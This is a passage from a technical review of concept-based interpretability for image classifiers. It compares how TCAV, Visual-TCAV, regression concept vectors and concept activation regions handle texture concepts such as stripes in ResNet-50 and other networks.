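In *E-TCAV*, Aslam and colleagues are more optimistic about layers, based on comparing each layer's TCAV scores with those from the average-pooling layer near the output. They measured agreement as one minus the absolute difference between the two scores, averaged over the concepts. Across four networks and five datasets, agreement was mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the pooling layer, so they argue that the pooling layer can be used in place of those layers.

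"Stripes" was the study's only ImageNet concept, tested on animals including zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. In ResNet-50, it produced some of the lowest agreement in the study. The table compares it with clinical features of skin lesions and with geometric shapes from a synthetic dataset. Layer4.2 is the layer closest to the output.

| ResNet-50 layer | Stripes, SVM | Stripes, difference of means | Skin features, difference of means | Geometric shapes, difference of means |
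|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| 4.1 | 0.932 | 0.662 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| 4.0 | 0.795 | 0.631 | 0.989 | 0.804 |
| 3.5 | 0.540 | 0.352 | 0.903 | 0.783 |
| 3.4 | 0.443 | 0.244 | 0.885 | 0.650 |

Each CAV at the pooling layer scores 0 or 1, so an earlier layer that always scored a neutral 0.5 would have an agreement of 0.5. With SVMs, layer3.5 does hardly better than this baseline, which a layer with no information about stripes would reach. With difference-of-means CAVs, layer3.4 and layer3.5 fall below the baseline, which suggests that they and the pooling layer give opposite results for at least some of the animals.

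The two studies mostly agree on stripes in ResNet-50. Nicolson and colleagues saw the scores change between layer4.1 and the layers before it. In the SVM results of Aslam and colleagues, layer4.1 closely resembles the pooling layer, but layer3.5 does not. Their conclusions differ because they asked different questions. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether scores were consistent across a range of layers that excluded the last one. Aslam and colleagues looked for layers near the output that a single calculation could replace.

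Aslam and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between layers to the SVM used to compute the CAVs. Difference-of-means CAVs improved agreement in most of their tests, but for stripes in ResNet-50 they worsened it at every layer except the last. Aslam and colleagues suggest that averages may give inferior CAVs on a dataset as complex as ImageNet, and they recommend SVMs there. Framing may also have contributed to the disagreement, because their striped pictures came from Broden. If "close-up" lowers a tiger's logit at one layer and raises it at another, the TCAV scores could reverse even if the effect of the stripes stayed the same.

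Stripes were the only concept tested on ImageNet, so the low agreement could come from the texture, the dataset or the concept source. The result also depends on the network. In the earliest layer tested in DenseNet-121, agreement for stripes was 0.992 with difference-of-means CAVs and 0.890 with SVMs. The corresponding figures in Inception-v3 were 0.665 and 0.810. If textures were inherently inconsistent across layers, agreement should have been low in DenseNet-121 too.

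These results also limit the claim that stripes act in early layers. The claim held for zebras in GoogLeNet, with other textures as negatives, but it doesn't hold for ResNet-50, where an analyst who tested only layer3.5 could easily conclude that stripes are irrelevant to tigers. Agreement with the pooling layer doesn't prove that a score is right, since all the late layers could encode the same unwanted feature from the concept pictures.

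### Are texture scores less stable?

If TCAV had particular trouble with textures, texture scores might vary more than those of other concepts when the analyst repeats the procedure with new negative examples. Aslam and colleagues report the average standard deviation of the scores over 30 CAVs. Each cell below gives the figure for SVM CAVs first, then the figure for difference-of-means CAVs.

| Concepts | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
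|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.134 / 0.047 | 0.127 / 0.079 | 0.120 / 0.040 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.120 / 0.123 | 0.132 / 0.070 | 0.095 / 0.106 |
| Skin-lesion features | 0.268 / 0.111 | 0.314 / 0.229 | 0.251 / 0.123 |
| Facial attributes | 0.042 / 0.000 | 0.149 / 0.003 | 0.082 / 0.000 |

TCAV scores for stripes are about as stable as those for geometric shapes when the CAVs are computed with SVMs, and more stable in two of the three networks when they are computed by difference of means. Scores for facial attributes, such as baldness and neckties, are more stable in most cases. These scores come from networks trained to choose between only two classes, which may make them easier to reproduce.

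The least stable group consists largely of patterns, including a mesh of pigment, streaks, and dots and globules, each in a regular and an irregular form. The comparison fits the idea that TCAV works poorly for subtle concepts at least as well as the idea that it works poorly for textures other than bold stripes. In the melanoma study by Nicolson and colleagues, linear classifiers could barely detect the same features, and had the same difficulty with blood vessels. A mesh of pigment in one part of a lesion is also a much fainter signal than a photograph full of stripes.

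TCAV scores can vary little across repeated tests and still be inaccurate. For stripes in ResNet-50, difference-of-means CAVs gave the most stable scores but also the largest disagreement between layers. Repeating the test at one layer would have made an analyst more confident in an answer that another layer contradicts.

### Forty-seven textures, ten materials and eleven colours

Most of the evidence so far concerns stripes or fur. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, covered far more textures but used a different method. They computed concept vectors for all 47 DTD textures, the ten materials in the Flickr Material Database and 11 colours from the Google-512 collection. They used the first fully connected layer of VGG16, which comes after the convolutional layers and does not keep the grid of image positions.

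They built each concept vector without negative examples. For each concept picture, they replaced every positive activation with 1 and the rest with 0. They scaled the resulting vectors to the same length and added them, so a unit's weight is roughly the share of concept pictures that activate it. They then searched ImageNet's validation photographs for those whose activations were closest in direction to the concept vector.

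For the textures and materials Gu and Tresp show, the retrieved pictures contained the right concept. This result comes from VGG16, one of the networks Soni and colleagues used, and is evidence against their hypothesis. It suggests that for many textures, a single late-layer direction learned from DTD's frame-filling photographs can also pick out the texture in ordinary scenes. The evidence is only qualitative, because Gu and Tresp show a few of the closest matches per concept and give no error rates.

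Gu and Tresp also compared concepts with classes using the cosine similarity between their vectors. Among the textures they show, "striped" came closest to "zebra", as in TCAV. In examples of individual predictions, the method matched "cracked" with a stone wall, "knitted" with a bath towel and "bumpy" with a strawberry. It matched a dalmatian with "freckled". DTD's "dotted" had a very low TCAV score for the dalmatian class, so this match suggests that DTD does contain a suitable texture under another word. The method also matched a streetcar with "porous", which Gu and Tresp mark as inappropriate. They point out that no word in DTD describes the texture of a whole streetcar.

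The cosine similarity between the vectors for two sets of pictures doesn't involve the logit. Zebra photographs contain stripes, so the vectors for "striped" and "zebra" would be similar even if the network ignored stripes when it chose a class. These matches show that the layer represents many textures, but not that TCAV would score them correctly.

### Colour as a whole-image feature

The photographs closest to Gu and Tresp's colour vectors, however, didn't show the colours in question. Gu and Tresp argue that colour isn't essential in such networks. When they converted ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale, the accuracy of VGG16 and AlexNet didn't drop significantly, and retraining recovered the loss. But retraining shows only that a network can learn to classify images without colour, not that the original network didn't use it. Accuracy could also have dropped sharply for a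 few classes even though the average loss was small.

In Kim and colleagues' results, colour was one of the easiest concepts for TCAV to detect, even though it can be as spread out as any texture. The linear classifiers for their colour CAVs were highly accurate at every layer, while those for objects and other complex concepts became more accurate in deeper layers. "Red" was also important for the class "fire engine".

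The difference between the methods can explain much of this. In an invented example, 1,000 units are active for almost any photograph and 20 more are active when it contains red. Without negative examples, the vector for "red" gives nearly all its weight to the 1,000 common units. A red photograph has a cosine similarity of 1 with that vector, and an otherwise identical one without red has 0.99, a gap that ordinary differences between scenes would easily hide. A CAV trained against photographs without red would concentrate on the 20 units that respond to red. Gu and Tresp's failure with colour is therefore no evidence that TCAV would fail. Their success with textures is more impressive, because textures must have stood out even without negative examples for contrast.

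Pahde and colleagues found that difference-of-means CAVs had an advantage for brightness, another property of a whole picture, just as they did for timestamps and parts of birds.

### Comparing textures with objects

A study would need to do two things to show that TCAV underperforms on textures. It would need to compute scores for many textures and many objects or parts under the same conditions, and check those scores against an independent measure of how much the network uses each concept. None of these studies does both, though Astolfi and colleagues' comparison of real and generated pictures comes closest in size. Several of their objects scored close to 1 with real photographs, while "dotted" scored very low for dalmatians, as did "woven" for overskirts.

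A gap between object and texture scores is hard to interpret without the independent measure. A network may not use weave to identify an overskirt, in which case a low score is correct. Analysts also tend to pair a class with an object that nearly defines it, such as a Siberian husky with a dogsled, and few textures are so closely tied to one class. A lower average for textures could therefore reflect weaker pairs rather than a problem with the method.

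Elements avoids this problem because its designers decided what each class depends on. In the unbiased network, stripes and the triangle shape both scored highly for "striped triangles", a class that needs both. This is the fairest comparison available, but the textures in Elements are much simpler than lace or fur.

The general claim that TCAV underperforms on textures is therefore unproven. The study that makes a similar claim tested only one texture, and its figures partly contradict the claim and may contain a copying error. The measurements support the narrower claim that in ResNet-50, the score for stripes depends heavily on the layer, and the usual checks of accuracy and stability don't reveal this dependence. Nicolson and colleagues' 96 ImageNet pairs could be used to start testing whether the dependence is specific to textures. Eighteen of the pairs involve "striped", "polka" or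 "meshed", and their consistency could be compared with that of the other 78 without training another CAV.

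## Methods better suited to textures

Several groups have modified TCAV in ways that help with textures, though mostly for other purposes. Each change addresses one of the difficulties described earlier but leaves others unsolved.

### Ignoring position

Most of the weights in a flattened CAV concern where things are, which is irrelevant to a texture. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, remove that information. They compute a difference-of-means CAV and average each channel's weights over all positions:

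*v̄*(*c*) = average over positions *p* of *v*(*p*, *c*)

Averaging the activations before subtracting would give the same pooled CAV. This CAV has only one weight per channel, so it can't fit chance differences between parts of the frame.

The pooled CAV also gives a map of where the layer responds to the concept in a particular picture:

*M*(*p*) = max(0, Σ over channels *c* of *v̄*(*c*) × *a*(*p*, *c*))

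De Santis and colleagues rescale this map so that 0 corresponds to a typical strong response in the negative photographs and 1 to a typical strong response in the concept photographs. For textures, the map helps check whether the CAV encodes the framing of the photographs. If a "striped" map is bright all over a close-up of marble, the CAV encodes something besides stripes.

Pooling doesn't help with textures that differ only in which channels are active together. In the earlier four-position example, the pooled CAV between the two textures is zero.

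### Integrated gradients

Visual-TCAV also replaces the sign of the gradient with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017. It starts from a baseline, here a layer in which every activation is zero, and raises all the activations in proportion until they reach their values for the picture. The attribution of each activation is its final value multiplied by the average gradient along the way:

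IG(*p*, *c*) = *a*(*p*, *c*) × ∫₀¹ *g*(*p*, *c*; *t*) d*t*

Here *g*(*p*, *c*; *t*) is the gradient of the class logit when all the activations are scaled to a fraction *t* of their final values. The attributions add up to the image's logit minus the baseline's.

The method handles responses that level off. In the earlier example, the zebra logit was 10*s*/(1 + *s*) for an amount of stripes *s*, and the gradient at *s* = 4 was only 0.4. The average gradient between *s* = 0 and *s* = 4 is 2, so the attribution is 4 × 2 = 8, which is the stripes' full contribution to the logit. At *s* = 0 the attribution is 0 because there are no stripes.

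A computer approximates the average by taking the gradient at a limited number of steps. De Santis and colleagues used 300 steps, but using only 20 changed their results by an average of less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients also help when a texture covers only part of a picture. They assign attribution only to activations already present in the picture, whereas a step along a CAV adds stripes to the background as well as the zebra. If the stripe channel is active on the zebra and inactive on the grass, the grass adds nothing to the channel's attribution.

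To get one number for a concept, De Santis and colleagues combine the attributions with the pooled CAV and the map:

concept attribution = Σ over *p* of *M̂*(*p*) × [Σ over *c* of *v̂*(*c*) × ÎG(*p*, *c*)]

The hats mark rescaled versions. *M̂* is the map rescaled to the range 0 to 1, and *v̂* is the pooled CAV with its negative weights set to zero and its largest weight set to 1. ÎG keeps only the positive attributions and scales them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rose most from the baseline. Averaging the result over many pictures gives a score for the class.

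TCAV can show that a texture counts against a class, as DTD's "dotted" seemed to do for dalmatians. Visual-TCAV discards negative values, so it gives such a texture an attribution close to zero.

### Testing Visual-TCAV against a known answer

De Santis and colleagues adapted the caption experiment with cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They replaced the caption, which had a fixed position, with a tag (a letter in a coloured square) whose size and position varied at random. They trained five small networks on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures had the right tag, then tested them on pictures with the wrong tag. A network that relied on the tags rather than the objects would misclassify these pictures.

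Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, and fastest for cucumbers. The cucumber pictures carried the taxi tag, and the networks classified most of them as taxis. The attributions for cucumbers and for the taxi tag closely followed these changes. The network trained entirely on tagged pictures had learned to classify anything without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra, and Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra tag almost no attribution. Ordinary TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in every network trained with tags, so they didn't show which mattered more.

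The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV. A network that uses both cues should have positive sensitivities to both, so two high scores can be correct. De Santis and colleagues also measured the attributions at the last convolutional layer, whose output the networks average over positions. If only a weighted sum follows, the gradient is the same for every picture and at every point along the integration path. Each CAV's TCAV score there must then be 0 or 1, and each attribution would be an activation times a weight. Visual-TCAV's advantage would come from measuring how much of a feature a picture contains, and the integration would add nothing.

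None of the tags was a texture, so the evidence for textures comes from ImageNet classifiers, where "striped" had a high attribution for "zebra" and "spotted" for "dalmatian". A network misclassified an ox in one photograph as a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. These results are plausible, but nobody knew in advance what the attributions should be.

De Santis and colleagues also tested the attributions by intervening in the network. For 49 pairs of concept and class, they gradually removed the component of the last layer's activations along the pooled CAV, and averaged the class logit over the removal. In ResNet50V2, a revised version of ResNet-50, this average was 14.2 for the concepts with the highest attribution for their class, 18.4 for those ranked second and 18.9 for those ranked third. The attributions are therefore a good indication of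 the effect of removing the direction. However, the same CAV defined both the attribution and the removal, so an error in the CAV would affect both.

The attribution for "striped" changed by less than 0.01 on average when the researchers used 30 example pictures instead of 120. Mixing random photographs into the concept set didn't change it much either, but this is expected because if a quarter of the concept pictures are random, the difference of means becomes three quarters as long and, on average, keeps its direction. A property that all the striped pictures share, such as close-up framing, does not average out in this way.

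The choice of baseline matters more. De Santis and colleagues replaced the zeros with average activations or random noise for five concept-class pairs, four of which used DTD textures. In the deepest layer, the attributions changed by 0.027 and 0.047 on average. These changes are small for a concept that explains half of a logit, but large compared with the average importance of 0.07 that Astolfi and colleagues found for real concepts.

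Visual-TCAV's attributions for different concepts can overlap, so they don't add up to the whole prediction. The method also can't guarantee that an analyst has tested every concept that matters. Even if "striped" has a high attribution, some pattern without a name could have a higher one. Vision transformers would require a different design of the method, because they mix information between patches, and a patch's activations may reflect another part of the image.

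The pooled CAV still inherits any fault in the concept photographs. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Visual-TCAV but uses regions cut from photographs instead of whole pictures. A segmentation model marks the area that shows a concept, such as striped fur, and the negatives are regions that show other concepts. This should help with DTD's framing, because both groups are cut-out regions, whereas DTD's frame-filling close-ups would be compared with ordinary scenes. But a striped region cut from an animal may also include the curve of its flank. ConEx can compute CAVs for vision transformers, but mapping where a concept appears in a picture remains an open problem for these networks.

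### Measuring a texture instead of labelling it

Many properties of textures are matters of degree, which suits the regression that Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller use in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*. Given a measurement *m*(*x*) for each picture *x*, they choose the weights **w** that minimise

Σ over pictures *x* of (*m*(*x*) − **w** · **a**(*x*))²

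The method needs no negative set, because pictures with low values provide the comparison. If all the pictures come from one source, they also tend to have the same framing.

For texture, the researchers used statistics that Haralick and colleagues introduced in 1973, which are calculated from how often pairs of grey levels occur next to each other. One, contrast, is the average squared difference in grey level between neighbouring pixels. Another is the ordinary correlation between a pixel's grey level and its neighbour's.

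The table below gives both for three small pictures, each made of four identical rows. The calculation uses horizontal neighbours and counts each pair in both directions.

| Pattern | Grey levels in each row | Average level | Contrast | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow stripes | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 1.5 | 9 | −1.00 |
| Broad stripes | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Gradual shading | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.45 |

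In the broad stripes, the three neighbouring pairs in each row differ by 0, 3 and 0. The squared differences are 0, 9 and 0, so the contrast, which is their mean, is 3. The measurement separates broad from narrow stripes, which even a Gram matrix couldn't do in the earlier example. But the vector is still one direction in one layer. If no weighted sum of the activations predicts the measurement well, the regression fits badly, and the analyst can at least see that.

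Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-101 that recognised tumours in patches of lymph-node tissue with 92 per cent accuracy. They fitted vectors for three measures of the texture of cell nuclei and three of their size or shape, using 300 patches of breast tissue with the nuclei already outlined. They then computed sensitivities for 300 other patches. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and correlation had a score of 0.1, so more contrast usually raised the tumour probability and more correlation usually lowered it. Both results agree with the grading system pathologists use, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality.

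The results for contrast and correlation may be a single finding. When each pixel pair is counted in both directions, contrast equals twice the variance of the grey levels times (1 − correlation), so at a given variance, contrast rises exactly when correlation falls.

All three texture measures and the area of the nuclei had clearly significant TCAV scores, while two shape measures, elongation and the Euler number, were unreliable. The Euler number is the number of separate pieces in a shape minus the number of holes, and it probably barely varies between nuclei. In this network at least, linear directions worked better for texture than for shape, the opposite of what Soni and colleagues suggested.

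The researchers also proposed a score meant to take account of magnitude:

Br = *R*² × (average sensitivity ÷ standard deviation of the sensitivities)

*R*² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. Dividing the scores by the largest absolute value then gave −1 for correlation and 0.25 for contrast. Br reduces the influence of badly fitted concepts, and the score for the Euler number fell to about zero. However, Br measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. Sensitivities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 give the same ratio as sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3.

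Like a classifier on a flattened layer, the regression can fit almost any values on its training patches, so *R*² is informative only on patches not used for training. According to the survey *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022), later work on breast tissue improved the fit by penalising large weights and removing spatial information, which is another reason to use pooling.

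The approach also needs a formula for the texture. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) describes its use on mammograms, where researchers already had standard image measurements. But Lucieri, Malik and colleagues rejected it for skin lesions in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) because features such as irregular streaks are hard to quantify. Most of DTD's words would be too. An analyst could easily measure the spacing of stripes, but "lacelike" has no obvious formula.

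### Regions instead of directions

A layer can distinguish striped from unstriped pictures even if no flat boundary separates them. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with striped zebras and tigers and unstriped lions and cows. Suppose a layer has two activations and places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. The difference between the two groups' means is also zero.

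Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a region that can have a curved boundary or several parts. They measure how close a point **h** in the layer is to the examples:

density(**h**) = average of *κ*(**h**, **h′**) over concept images − average of *κ*(**h**, **h′**) over negatives

Here **h′** is the layer's activations for an example image, and *κ* = exp(−(*γ* × distance)²), which is 1 at zero distance and falls quickly as the distance grows. With *γ* = 1, the density is about 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 at the zebra corner and −0.48 at the lion corner. The density has the correct sign for all four animals. In practice, a support vector machine with the same *κ* determines the region's boundary.

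The four pictures in the co-occurrence example form a square, like the animals. Pictures of different textures are 2 apart, along the sides, and shifted copies of the same texture are √8 apart, along the diagonals. A region can therefore separate two textures that no CAV can. But it relies on pictures being close to the examples used to fit it, so it would need examples of every shift. Pooling first doesn't help, because it makes all four pictures identical.

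For 112 attributes of birds, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted each region and each CAV on 200 pictures with the attribute and 200 without it. In the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, regions were 89 per cent accurate and CAVs 87 per cent, each with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. Regions had a larger advantage in Inception-v3. They compared individual concepts only for handwritten digits and heartbeats, and regions were more accurate for every concept, but none of these concepts was a texture.

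The bird attributes include patterns such as "striped back", but the accuracies may be weak evidence that the regions represent stripes. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose attributes clearly linked to particular species, and the same species appeared in the training and test pictures. A region could therefore reach a high accuracy by enclosing every cluster of species with striped backs, without representing stripes at all. Testing the region on species left out of the fitting would show whether it had done this.

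Their replacement for the TCAV score, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region, and it uses no gradient. If every zebra photograph lies in the "striped" region, the score is 1, even if the network does not use stripes to classify zebras. In the bird network, TCAR scores correlated at 0.86 with the share of each class's images that had the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores. This comparison favors methods that detect whether a concept is present, whereas TCAV is meant to find concepts that affect the logit.

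Crabbé and van der Schaar do give a formula that brings the logit back in:

*S*(*x*) = gradient of the density at **a**(*x*) · **g**(*x*)

The gradient of the density acts as a CAV that can vary between images. This would suit textures whose effect on the activations depends on where the pattern starts, but the TCAR experiments don't test this.

### A check for stripes and zebras

An analyst can use several of these ideas to check whether stripes raise a ResNet-50's zebra logit. The concept images are DTD's 120 striped photographs, and the two sets of negatives are 120 random photographs and 120 dotted and meshed ones. The analyst computes flattened and pooled difference-of-means CAVs against each set of negatives at layer3.5, layer4.0 and layer4.1, then tests them on a separate set of zebra images, which gives 12 TCAV scores. To use a pooled CAV in the usual formula, the analyst repeats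 its channel weights at every position. Redrawing both the concept images and the negatives shows how much each score varies by chance.

If the flattened and pooled CAVs disagree, the position weights are affecting the result. If the gap shrinks when the analyst uses more photographs, the cause was probably chance. If it remains, the concept photographs may show stripes more often in one part of the frame, and the spatial norms should show where. This comparison does not work at the last convolutional layer, because the gradient there is the same at every position and both CAVs must give the same sign.

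*Random and texture negatives disagree.* If stripes score high against random photographs but neutral against other textures, this suggests that the CAV encodes close-ups or that the network responds to any bold pattern. To tell which, the analyst can score "marbled" against random photographs. If that score is also high, close-up framing is the more likely explanation. If stripes score high only against other textures, this could mean that dots and mesh lower the zebra logit or that framing hides the effect of stripes in the random comparison.

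If the TCAV score is neutral at layer3.5 and high at layer4.1, the network may link stripes to zebras only late in its processing, or the late CAV may partly represent "zebra" itself. If striped shirts and awnings have much lower values along the late CAV than striped animals do, that CAV probably encodes more than stripes.

In the final step, the analyst compares the zebra logit and the value **v** · **a**(*x*) along the CAV between original zebra photographs and copies edited to replace the stripes with a plain coat. A control edit, such as recolouring the grass, shows how much editing alone changes the logit. If removing the stripes lowers the logit from 15 to 10 and recolouring the grass lowers it to 14, about four of the five points are due to the stripes.

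| Value along the CAV after removal | Zebra logit after removal | TCAV score | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | High | Stripes matter, and TCAV detected it |
| Falls | Falls | Neutral or low | Stripes matter, but TCAV missed their influence |
| Falls | Barely changes | High | More stripes raise the logit, but only slightly |
| Barely changes | Falls | High | Stripes matter, but the CAV encodes something else |
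| Falls | Barely changes | Neutral | The layer encodes stripes, but the class doesn't depend on them |

In the fourth case, an analyst looking only at the TCAV score and the logit would take their agreement as confirmation. The same concept photographs could then lead to a wrong conclusion about another class, such as "tiger" or "honeycomb".
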